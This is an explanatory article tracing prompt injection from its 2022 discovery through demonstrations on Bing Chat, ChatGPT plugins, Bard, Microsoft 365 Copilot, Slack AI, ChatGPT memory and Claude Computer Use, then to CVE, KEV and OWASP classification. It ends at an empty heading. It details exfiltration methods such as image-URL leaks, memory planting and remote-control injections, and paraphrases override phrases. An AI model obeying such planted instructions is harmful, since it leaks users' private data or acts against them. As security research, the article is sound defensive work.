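# Prompt injection: from hypothesized attack to exploited vulnerability

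## What prompt injection is and what counts as exploitation

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. A large language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Chatbots run on these models, as do many email assistants, search tools and programming aids. Companies have also connected the models to tools that let them send messages, edit files or run commands. A model that can act in this way is usually called an agent. Injected text can make a chatbot write something silly, and it can make an agent move somebody's files.

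Researchers described prompt injection in 2022, before most of the products it now threatens existed, so its history is a test of the broader claim that anticipated AI attacks arrive once deployment makes them valuable. The result depends a good deal on which of three easily confused events counts as arrival: a demonstration, a numbered vulnerability, or a theft.

### One stream for instructions and data

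Suppose a developer builds a translation service on a language model. The software places the customer's text below the developer's fixed instruction to translate from English to French, and the model receives both as a single piece of text. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed with OpenAI's GPT-3 that instructions in the customer's text could override the developer's. Instead of an ordinary sentence, Goodside entered an instruction to ignore the directions above it and give a mocking phrase as the translation, and GPT-3 did so. It gave the phrase again even after Goodside added a warning to the developer's instruction that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not fall for them.

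The programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, passed the example on a day later and proposed the name, after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If a program pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, the visitor can write input that the database will run as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added a note in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

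*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. A database engine treats commands and stored values differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions, or mark which passages are data, but David C regards both as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

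Developers of current chat systems wrap each stretch of text in tags that give its role: the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own reply, or the output of a tool such as a web browser. The roles are ranked, and the model is supposed to treat tool output as information rather than as commands. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined whether the tags have that effect inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity which tag enclosed a passage. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the probes to text whose style didn't match its tag. In one model, the probes classified text that sounded like a user's request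 but was tagged as tool output as roughly 88% user and 9% tool.

So the model recognises a speaker largely by manner, which anyone can imitate. Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulated attempts to make agents leak data. The success rate was 2% where the probes found the least confusion about who was speaking and 70% where they found the most. This correlation could have other causes, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that tags form a working barrier.

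The weakness depends partly on how models are designed. *ASIDE* (2025) reports that ordinary models turn a token into the same internal vector whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. It proposes rotating the vectors of the data so that the two kinds differ from the model's first layer onward. Models with this change scored better at keeping instructions and data apart, even without special safety training. However, the change only improves the separation, whereas databases can enforce it completely.

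### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Goodside's example is a direct prompt injection, because the person using the system typed it in. This kind of attack usually harms the developer, whose service does something other than its job or reveals its hidden instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in outside content, such as an email, a web page or a bug report, which the system later reads while working for somebody else. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person talking to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, which introduced the term "indirect prompt injection", Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) asked what would follow if that were false.

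David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score a CV against a job's requirements. The candidate has hidden a request for approval in the CV, and does this without an account on the recruiter's system.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although many people use the terms interchangeably. *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry by MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains public security catalogues, defines jailbreaking as getting a model to ignore or circumvent its safety behaviour, so that it produces what its makers meant it to withhold. Willison (2024) distinguishes the two by what the attacker defeats. In Willison's definitions, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a jailbreak subverts the model's own safety filters, while prompt injection targets an application and is possible only if that application joins a developer's trusted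 prompt to untrusted text.

On this view, a person who talks a bare chatbot into giving forbidden advice has jailbroken it but has not carried out a prompt injection. An email that gets an assistant to forward the owner's messages to a stranger is prompt injection but not jailbreaking, because the assistant is allowed to forward mail and the only thing wrong is who asked. Some attacks do both, for instance when a user's message imitates the operator's instructions to get around a safety rule. Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two, and think prompt injection means coaxing embarrassing remarks out of a chatbot, conclude that it is the model vendor's problem and ignore it.

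### How an indirect attack runs

In an indirect attack, the attacker first plants instructions in something that the target system is likely to read. Greshake and colleagues listed public web pages, social media posts, code repositories and emails among the possible places. The instructions need not be visible to people. The researchers found that a chat assistant built into a web browser would take in text on a web page even when the user could not see that text.

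The next step is retrieval, in which the system fetches the planted text during ordinary work, for example when a user asks for a summary of the page that contains it or a search returns it. Some systems fetch text without anyone asking, such as an assistant that processes incoming mail automatically. Security researchers call an attack zero-click if the victim never has to do anything with the malicious content.

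The model must then follow the instruction, which is the uncertain step. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an instruction that works in one run may fail in the next. A successful demonstration therefore shows that an attack can work, but gives little evidence of how often it would.

The effect comes last and depends on what the system can do. Greshake and colleagues list possible effects, including sending private data to the attacker, recommending a fraudulent website, giving a slanted summary of a document, and mailing the planted text to new victims. To find the upper limit, David C suggests imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the system's tools. Security engineers have long called this pattern the "confused deputy", in which someone tricks a program into using privileges that the person lacks.

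The steps also matter when judging evidence. A hostile instruction on a web page proves that somebody planted it, but not that any system read it, obeyed it and did harm. Evidence of those later steps is usually in logs that only the victim or the vendor holds.

Willison attributed the danger of data theft to a combination of three capabilities, the "lethal trifecta". The agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and it can communicate with the outside, which allows the data to be removed, or exfiltrated. The attacker needs all three, because the attack reaches the agent through the untrusted content and the private data leaves through the outside communication.

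These three conditions easily occur together. Access to an inbox gives an agent both private messages and messages from strangers. The ability to load an image from a web address or show the user a link can be enough to leak data. Willison worries especially about people who assemble their own agents from tools by different makers, since each tool may be reasonable alone and no single vendor can see the combination.

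The trifecta covers data theft but not every kind of harm. An agent with permission to delete files can do damage without reading private data or contacting anyone.

### What a CVE, a CWE, a CVSS score and a KEV entry prove

Reports of prompt injection flaws tend to include an identifier or a score. These usually aren't signs of an attack, though readers can easily assume they are.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one specific vulnerability in one product. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the CVE programme. Its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains that software vendors, open-source projects, research groups and other volunteers assign the numbers, each for an agreed range of products. To publish a record, they must supply the number, a description and at least one public reference,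 but they don't have to show that an attack took place. A CVE assigned by the vendor amounts to an admission that the flaw was real, but the vendor may disagree with one assigned by an outside body. The lack of a CVE proves very little either way.

A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) entry describes a type of mistake. The closest to prompt injection is MITRE's *CWE-1427*, which covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that the model fails to tell a user's input from the developer's directives. Goodside's translation example fits that description well. For indirect injection, however, MITRE advises that another entry may fit better, because the root cause may be misplaced trust in a third party's content. CWE-1427 is therefore a poor basis for counting prompt injection vulnerabilities. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public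 vulnerability database, lists only 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, the latest from August 2026, and flaws that arise from indirect injection may well be filed under other entries.

CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10. Most reports quote the base score, which reflects qualities of a flaw that stay constant over time and across users, according to the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*. A flaw can score above 9 on the day it is discovered, even if no attacker knows about it. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards institute NIST, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Version 4.0 has a separate group of threat metrics for evidence of exploitation, but quoted scores often leave them out. The security company Rapid7 (2023) notes that the organisations using the affected software have to supply those metrics themselves.

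The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is the only one of the four that concerns what attackers have done. CISA adds a vulnerability when it has a CVE, there is reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild, and users have a clear remedy to apply. Security research, published proofs of concept, and scanning for vulnerable machines do not count as exploitation. Failed attacks do count, including attacks on a honeypot, a decoy that defenders set up to attract intruders. A KEV entry therefore shows that someone tried to exploit the vulnerability, but not whether the attempt caused any harm.

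Absence from the catalogue is harder to interpret, because a successful attack on an agent that a company built for its own use would normally have no CVE and so could not be listed. It is also unclear how strictly CISA would apply its definition of active exploitation to prompt injection. The definition requires the execution of malicious code without the system owner's permission, but an injected instruction is ordinary language, and the agent may carry it out with its ordinary tools.

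CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* records when CISA listed a flaw, which may be long after the flaw became known. In July 2025, for example, CISA added a flaw in a network tool with a CVE number from 2014. According to ExecutiveGov, a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June uses four criteria to determine how urgently US federal agencies must repair a flaw: its listing in the catalog, public exposure, the ease of automating an attack, and the control an attacker would gain.

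### Six stages of arrival

Since no single label settles whether an attack has arrived, it helps to place each case on a scale of six stages:

1. Hypothesis: someone describes the attack in public as a thing that could happen.
2. Demonstration on a test system: researchers make it work on software that they set up for the purpose.
3. Demonstration on a live product: researchers make it work on a product in ordinary use, normally against their own accounts.
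4. Acknowledged vulnerability: the vendor, or a body entitled to assign CVEs, confirms the flaw.
5. Attempt in the wild: someone aims the attack, outside research and testing, at systems whose owners did not consent, whether or not it works.
6. Confirmed malicious success: evidence shows that the attack had its intended effect on a real victim.

A CVE belongs to the acknowledgement stage, whatever its CVSS score. A KEV entry is evidence of an attempted attack in the wild, but establishing that the attack succeeded requires further evidence, such as a victim's account or an investigator's logs.

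Cases do not always move up the scale one stage at a time, and some skip stages. EchoLeak, a data-theft flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was both a demonstration on a live product and an acknowledged vulnerability when it became public in June 2025. It had no known victim, whereas the Cline incident of 2026 involved an actual attacker. Three days after Willison's article of September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and strangers promptly injected instructions that made it post nonsense and a mock threat. They needed neither a test system nor a CVE. This was direct injection and largely mischief, so whether it was malicious is debatable, but the owner had not consented and the instructions worked.

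## The first warnings and demonstrations, 2022 to 2024

### Who found the attack and who named it

The earliest known report of prompt injection was a private email. On 3 May 2022, Jon Cefalu of Preamble, a small AI safety company, told OpenAI that text from a user could override a developer's instructions to GPT-3. The first examples involved classification, in which the developer asks the model to label a piece of text. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggestions for reducing the risk on 19 May. It otherwise kept the matter private, as security researchers usually do while a vendor looks for a fix.

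Ten days after Cefalu's first email, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva publicly asked whether services built on GPT-3 might be open to something like SQL injection, and used the phrase "prompt-injection attack". The user suggested that such an attack could get the model to repeat the developer's original instruction, but did not report testing it. The tweet appeared four months before the article that popularized the name, and in August 2025 Willison credited it as the source of the term.

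Goodside posted the translation examples on 11 September 2022, and Willison wrote them up the next day. Preamble's researchers had also just gone public, with an academic paper that a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, dates to days before strangers hijacked the remote-work Twitter bot. The paper, by Branch and colleagues, tested GPT-3 and three smaller, older language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), manually written inputs could make such models drop the developer's classification task and carry out a different one. The weakness was therefore not limited to one company's model.

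Preamble dates the release of its emails to 22 September. In a comment on *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, Cefalu said the secrecy had ended because the issue was in the news and somebody had by then used the attack "in the wild". Cefalu also hoped to popularise the phrase "Harvard Architecture Language Model" for a kind of model that did not exist, named after a type of computer that keeps its instructions and data in separate memories.

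Preamble's claim to have been first rests mainly on its own dated emails. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), written for the security firm NCC Group, gives the same order of events. *Trust No AI*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (2024), does too, but it cites Preamble's page for this, so the agreement is not independent proof. Cefalu's report was secret, so the tweet and Goodside's examples were probably separate discoveries. If so, three people had much the same idea within about four months, which suggests that it was not hard to find.

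Willison also recorded how quickly people got past the first defences. Goodside proposed putting the user's text in quotation marks inside a fixed format, and Brian Mastenbrook found an input that seemed to defeat it. One OpenAI model already accepted the instruction and the text to be processed in separate fields, but text in the second field could still override the instruction. Others suggested using a second model to look for attacks, and Marco Buono got past such a detector with a text that instructed it to report nothing.

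The guess in the May tweet was also right. Willison got GPT-3 to print the developer's prompt along with a translation, and a Twitter user got the remote-work bot to reveal its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work. This embarrassed the startup, but the bot had no private data and no tools beyond its own Twitter account.

### From the user's own prompt to retrieved text

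All of these were direct injections. A developer could reasonably see them as a nuisance, since users who hijacked a chatbot mostly got strange answers to their own questions. That reasoning did not apply to the indirect form, which Greshake and colleagues described in February 2023, because it made the user the victim.

ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users soon after its release, and companies were rapidly connecting similar models to other software. Within a few months, Microsoft put one into its Bing search engine and announced others for its office and security products, Google introduced Bard, and OpenAI opened ChatGPT to plugins, add-ons that let it use outside services. Greshake and colleagues had started building mock applications before any of these products launched, guessing at what was coming, and later found that their guesses closely matched the real products.

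Besides planted web pages and emails, the researchers considered attacks in which users pasted the malicious instruction themselves, for instance by copying a passage from a web page where the attacker had inserted it. To escape notice, the attacker could use a short instruction directing the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, or encode the instruction so that a simple filter would not recognise it.

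They sorted the possible harms into six groups:

- information gathering, such as the theft of private data or chat histories;
- fraud, where the assistant passes on a scam in its own voice;
- intrusion, meaning that the attacker gains lasting or remote control of the assistant, or access to other systems through it;
- malware, including planted text that spreads itself from one assistant to another;
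- manipulated content, such as false summaries and hidden advertising;
- loss of availability, where the assistant stops working or works badly.

The attacker did not have to plan every move in these attacks. In one test the researchers instructed Bing Chat to find out a user's real name without raising suspicion. When a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather, Bing Chat answered and then began asking friendly personal questions that the researchers had not supplied. It learned that the user was a journalist and asked whether the journalist wrote under a real name. Once it had the name, it made up a story about an exclusive online community to get the user to click a link that contained the name.

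### What ran on live products and what ran on imitations

This conversation took place on a live product, but many of the paper's other demonstrations did not. The distinction is easy to miss because the paper groups its results by threat and presents both kinds of system together.

The synthetic applications were chat programs that the researchers built on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4. They gave the programs simulated tools for searching, opening web pages, reading and sending email, looking up an address book and storing notes. The tools returned only prepared content and could not contact real systems. An email assistant read a message containing an injection, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the injection to them. Another program fetched new instructions from a mock attacker's server before it answered the user. A third saved part of an injection in its notes. After a reset,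 it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the previous conversation, and the injection then took effect again.

The researchers tested Bing Chat through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that let the chatbot read the page the user had open. They put their instructions in invisible comments in web pages stored on their own computers, so that no one else could come across them. Following these instructions, Bing Chat told its user about a free gift card to get account details, and offered malicious links as further reading. It also gave false summaries of search results, denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and avoided using the New York Times as a source. Other injections kept it running background tasks until it timed out.

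Microsoft's filter for Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak prompt, as in earlier attacks, but it did not block such prompts when they arrived inside a web page.

The third target was GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code to programmers. The researchers hid instructions in a comment inside a software package, and Copilot's suggestions changed when a programmer had that package open. The effect was fragile and much weaker in larger programs. Copilot's method of choosing which code to show the model was secret, so Greshake and colleagues left open whether the attack would work in practice.

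The researchers had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant for Microsoft's office programs. These were the products that would connect a model to private mail and documents, so the predictions of automatic data theft and self-spreading email were based on the imitations. The live tests mostly showed a chatbot misleading its user. The paper also gives no success rates, although the researchers say that their injections often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes.

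The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but were unsure whether they had found a new vulnerability in the usual sense, since prompts were already known to steer language models. Vendors relied on this ambiguity for the next two years.

All six threats have since appeared in real products, most of them by the end of 2024. Some developed further after that. For example, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studies how common planted instructions have become, how they work and what the people who plant them want.

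| Predicted threat | Where Greshake and colleagues tested it | First stage reached in a later case |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Synthetic application and Bing Chat | Acknowledged vulnerability: Bing Chat (2023), followed by EchoLeak (2025) |
| Fraud | Bing Chat | Demonstration on a live product: Google Docs (2023) |
| Intrusion | Synthetic application and GitHub Copilot | Demonstration on a live product: ChatGPT plugins (2023), followed by the Cline incident (2026) |
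| Malware | Bing Chat for malicious links, synthetic application for self-spreading text | Demonstration on a live product: Claude Computer Use (2024) |
| Manipulated content | Bing Chat | Demonstration on a live product: ChatGPT with YouTube transcripts (2023), followed by the attempts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* |
| Loss of availability | Bing Chat | Demonstration on a live product: Microsoft 365 Copilot (by 2024) |

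### Browsing and plugins

Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, produced many of these live demonstrations. He usually waited for a company to give its chatbot access to something new, then checked whether planted text could reach it.

Bing Chat could read the open web page and the user's conversation, and it could display images. To display an image, a browser requests the file from the server named in the image's address, which can also carry other text. Rehberger planted text on a page that made Bing Chat put a summary of the page and the conversation into an image address. The browser then sent the summary to Rehberger's server without a click from the user. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* recounts that a secret on the page leaked too. An attacker could plant such text in a comment or an advertisement, without owning the page.

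Rehberger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023. Microsoft acknowledged it and told Rehberger on 15 June that a fix was in place. As far as Rehberger could tell, Microsoft had restricted images to a few of its own sites. This stopped data from leaking through images, but planted text could still take control of the chatbot.

ChatGPT's plugins let attackers do more, since some of them could act on the user's behalf. Early examples were mild. Willison (2023), in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, relayed a case in which somebody added instructions to the end of a video's transcript, and a plugin that summarised the video fed them to ChatGPT. Rehberger then found that text on a web page could make ChatGPT call a second plugin that the user had not asked for. In the first test, ChatGPT started searching for flights. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs,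 Websites and More* reported that instructions in PDFs could also trigger other plugins.

The serious version involved Zapier, a service that connects applications and, with the user's permission, let ChatGPT read the user's email. When the user asked ChatGPT to open a web page, text on that page made ChatGPT fetch the user's latest email, summarise it and send the summary to an address that Rehberger controlled. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration of private data theft through ChatGPT plugins that Willison had seen. Greshake and colleagues had tried email attacks on an imitation three months earlier, whereas Rehberger read a real inbox, though only as a test.

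Zapier responded promptly by requiring the user to confirm the action. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* stresses that the confirmation must be one that only the user can give. If it were a link in the chat, the injected text could make ChatGPT open it.

A plugin named Chat with Code could change settings on GitHub, the site where programmers store their code. Rehberger showed that a web page could use it to make a user's private code repositories public. Then a user complained on Reddit that ChatGPT had unexpectedly posted a bug report on GitHub, apparently without any attacker involved. After the complaint spread, OpenAI removed the plugin for breaking its rule that plugins must ask for confirmation, as Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* records. OpenAI later dropped plugins. Their replacement requires ChatGPT to ask the user before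 taking an action marked as consequential, but this protection depends on the developer remembering to mark it.

ChatGPT had the same image flaw as Bing Chat. Rehberger reported it on 9 April 2023, one day after the Bing Chat report. OpenAI's decision was "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*. By November, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and Discord had all fixed versions of the flaw in their products, according to slides from Embrace The Red's *37C3 New Important Instructions*. ChatGPT was the only product listed in the slides without a fix.

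In December 2023 OpenAI introduced a partial fix. ChatGPT's website began asking an OpenAI service whether an image address was safe before loading it. The service still approved some addresses on unfamiliar servers, and Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes how Rehberger leaked a two-letter word by requesting a separate image for each letter. This was slow and much easier to notice than the original attack. The iPhone app did not have the check, and neither did the Mac app when it came out in 2024.

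### Mail, documents and workplace chat

In 2023, Google gave Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, access to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs. Anyone can share a Google document with a stranger, so an attacker could put text within Bard's reach without the victim's permission. Rehberger worked with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake on a document that made Bard copy the start of the user's conversation into an image address. Google already restricted images to its own domains, which seemed to block the attack. But one of those domains had a service that lets anyone host small programs, and Rehberger used such a program to collect the data.

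Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed the fix a month later. According to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, Google had left the image restriction unchanged and seemed to have added a filter that stopped Bard from putting data into web addresses. The case shows that a list of approved sites is less safe than it sounds if outsiders can run their own programs on one of them.

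Google was less responsive to a fraud risk that Rehberger demonstrated in June 2023. He showed that hidden text in a Google document could make the document's AI summary tell the reader to call a scammer's phone number. In December 2024 he wrote that the issue was still unresolved. Vendors usually responded to this kind of attack with a notice that AI output may be wrong. This may help users catch accidental errors, but it is a weak defence against a scam that seems to come from their own software.

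Microsoft 365 Copilot could search a user's mail and documents, which made it the closest of these products to the assistant Greshake and colleagues had imagined. In February 2024 Rehberger found that a single malicious email or shared document could make Copilot search for other messages and add their contents to a link in invisible characters. If the user clicked the link, the contents went to the attacker. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw* (2024) notes that one-time login codes were among the data at risk. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

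Copilot also had access to the user's name, job title and manager. Rehberger used this to write injections that took effect only when a particular person opened the email, so a message could target a company's chief executive and be harmless to everyone else. Another injection made Copilot refuse to summarise the email. The attack on stored mail was limited because it needed a click. EchoLeak later removed that requirement, although Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, still regarded it as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products.

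Slack AI, an assistant in the workplace messaging service Slack, answered questions by searching messages in a company's public channels and any private channels the user belonged to. The security company PromptArmor reported a flaw in it on 14 August 2024, the same day Slack extended the assistant to uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attack on a user who had stored an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel with no other members. The attacker had an account in the same company workspace but no access to that channel. The attacker created a public channel that nobody else joined and posted an instruction there. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the assistant retrieved both messages and followed the instruction. It replied with what looked like an error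 message and a link for logging in again. The link contained the key, and clicking it would send the key to the attacker. The same method could also deliver an ordinary phishing link.

Slack asked for more information and, after receiving it, told PromptArmor on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It explained that all members of a workspace can search messages in public channels, and that this was intended. This was true but did not address PromptArmor's complaint that the attacker's public message could control what Slack AI did with the victim's private message.

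PromptArmor published its account the next day, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said the problem arose "under very limited and specific circumstances" and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The attacker did need an account in the workspace and a click from the victim, which supports the first claim. PromptArmor thought the new file search would remove the need for an account, because an employee might download a PDF with hidden instructions and upload it to Slack. It had tested Slack before that change, however, and did not try this.

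### Lasting memory and control of a computer

Until 2024, an attack on ChatGPT normally ended with the conversation. That changed with memory, a feature that lets ChatGPT keep facts about a user and use them in later chats. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reports that OpenAI introduced memory in February 2024 and extended it to free and paying users by September.

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes Rehberger's finding that a web page, document or image could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. ChatGPT's macOS app still lacked the image check added the previous December, so after the user encountered the malicious content once, the planted instruction could send out everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT answered, including in every new chat.

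OpenAI closed Rehberger's first report because it considered planting memories a "safety" issue, not a security issue, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT vulnerability allows hackers record sessions indefinitely*. Rehberger then built the complete data-theft demonstration and reported again, and OpenAI released a fix for the app in September 2024. The fix blocked the route for sending data out. An attacker could still plant a memory, for example to make ChatGPT refuse all further questions, because OpenAI had decided that ChatGPT did not need the user's approval before saving one.

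The false memory was dangerous because it could be combined with a leak that OpenAI had known about since April 2023 and had fixed in only some of its apps. OpenAI's first answer is understandable if the memory is considered alone, since it steals nothing by itself, but a vendor that judges each weakness separately will tend to underrate both.

Later in 2024, at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Rehberger presented a further attack in which a compromised memory made ChatGPT repeatedly check a server for new instructions. Greshake and colleagues had shown lasting infection and remote control in 2023, but on a synthetic application, where the most visible effect was that the program began to talk like a pirate. Less than two years later, both worked on ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users.

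Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, released in 2024, could operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Rehberger put a short, plainly worded request on a web page, and Claude downloaded a program from the page and ran it, which gave Rehberger remote control of the machine. The attack needed little more than this request, whereas earlier ones had needed a clever way to get data out of a chat window.

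Attacks became more elaborate as products gained new abilities. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 prominent studies and incidents and divided each attack into up to seven steps. Early attacks had three: injecting the prompt, bypassing the model's safety rules, and causing harm. Recent ones had five, because attackers could now also do things like make an infection last or send it new commands. Many of the cases came from researchers looking for impressive results, so the sample shows what had become possible better than it shows what criminals were doing.

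### What was known about malicious use by the end of 2024

People described prompt injection as "in the wild" from September 2022, but not always with the same meaning. Cefalu used the phrase soon after the pranks on the remote-work Twitter bot. Willison used it in May 2023 for the YouTube transcript, although Rehberger had posted videos of that kind for testing. Embrace The Red used it for the Zapier attack, where it meant only that the flaw existed in a real product. Of these, the Twitter bot is the only clear case of people attacking somebody else's system.

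By early 2023, people had already hidden instructions for Bing Chat or GPT-4 on their personal web pages. Greshake and colleagues cite this as anecdotal evidence that attacks through search would work, but do not report any harm. In December 2024 the Guardian tested ChatGPT's new search tool and found that invisible text on a page could make the tool give a good verdict on a product with bad reviews. A dishonest seller could use this technique, but the Guardian had set up the test itself.

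The first use of hidden prompts in CVs is harder to date. David C's example of a CV containing a hidden request was hypothetical, but any applicant could try this with white text on a white background. Applicants can benefit without stealing anything, and they risk little more than rejection. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that applicants were trying to trick recruiters' AI tools, but this does not establish when they began or how often it worked.

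The cases that Rehberger collected in December 2024 were his own demonstrations, although the paper calls them "real-world exploits". They show that the flaws were real and that vendors fixed many of them, but they include no named victim. Greshake and colleagues had expected prompt injection to attract attackers because it was cheap and required little skill. Nearly two years later, no data theft by this method had been documented in any of these products, perhaps because many of the attacks still depended on a user opening the right page or clicking the right link.

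Some attacks may have gone unnoticed. A browser does not alert the user when it loads an image that leaks data, and the memory planted in ChatGPT worked quietly in later conversations. Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorised access, but it said so only a day after its patch. In PromptArmor's main demonstration, Slack AI cited the victim's own message as its source and left out the attacker's, so an employee who clicked the link would have had little reason to suspect that anyone else was involved.

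## How prompt injection was listed, classified and given CVE numbers

Security organisations treated prompt injection as a leading risk before anyone had documented a theft that used it. On 1 August 2023 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published version 1.0 of a Top 10 for applications built on language models. OWASP (2023) put prompt injection first and covered both its direct and indirect forms.

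### How OWASP chose its number one

Steve Wilson started the list on his own. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, he recalls looking for work on the security of language models in spring 2023 and finding some papers and blog posts but very little organised research. He summarised them with ChatGPT, gave it a few entries from OWASP's existing list for web applications, and asked for a draft in the same format. The first version took a weekend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*.

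A much larger group then reworked the list. Version 1.1, dated October 2023, describes a team of nearly 500 experts, with more than 125 active contributors (OWASP, 2023). The team proposed vulnerabilities for a month, wrote up 43, and cut these to ten in several rounds of voting. OWASP's account of the method includes no count of attacks, of which there were very few in mid-2023.

The entry on prompt injection ends with twelve references. Half are by Rehberger or Greshake, alone or with colleagues. These include Rehberger's posts on ChatGPT plugins and the 2023 paper on indirect injection. The rest are design advice or research on attacks and defences. Judging by their titles, none reports a malicious attack.

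OWASP's attack scenarios were hypothetical too, though some resembled what Rehberger had already done. In one, a web page makes an assistant leak a conversation through an image address, as in the Bing Chat demonstration. In another, a page makes a plugin delete the user's emails, whereas the Zapier test only read a message.

The entry gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, a confusion Willison later complained about. Its advice on defences was sounder. OWASP saw no foolproof way to prevent prompt injection within the model itself, so it advised developers to treat the model as an untrusted user, give it as few privileges as possible, and ask a person to approve actions such as sending or deleting email.

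A vote like this is good evidence of what specialists expected at the time, but only weak evidence of how much harm an attack was doing. When OWASP made its prediction, the clearest known attack on someone else's system was still the prank on the remote-work Twitter bot.

Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates the 2025 edition to November 2024. Prompt injection kept first place, and OWASP now treated jailbreaking as one form of it. OWASP also extended the entry to instructions hidden in images and warned that neither fine-tuning a model nor having it retrieve documents removes the weakness. Earlier evidence had consisted of demonstrations, but one of the attack scenarios now cited a CVE for an email assistant called EmailGPT, though without a known victim.

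OWASP (2026) ranked prompt injection first again in its 2026 edition, which drew on thousands of real AI security incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked by incidents alone. It stayed first because incidents counted for only a quarter of the result. ReversingLabs explains that this weight can move an entry by a tier when opinion and evidence are far apart, but cannot reorder the whole list.

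OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be true, but the public count would be much the same if few attackers had tried. The way incidents are classified may also lower the count. If an injected email makes an agent leak customer records, someone recording the incident could reasonably file it under disclosure of sensitive information. That risk ranks second, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that practitioners' opinions of it closely match the recorded incidents.

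MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the same organisation that maintains the CWE list, labels each case study as either an "exercise", in which researchers carried out the attack, or an "incident". For each case, a reader can therefore distinguish the third stage of arrival from the fifth and sixth, which a single ranking does not allow. The labels do not show how common an attack is, because ATLAS collects instructive cases and does not record every attack.

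### The first numbered flaws

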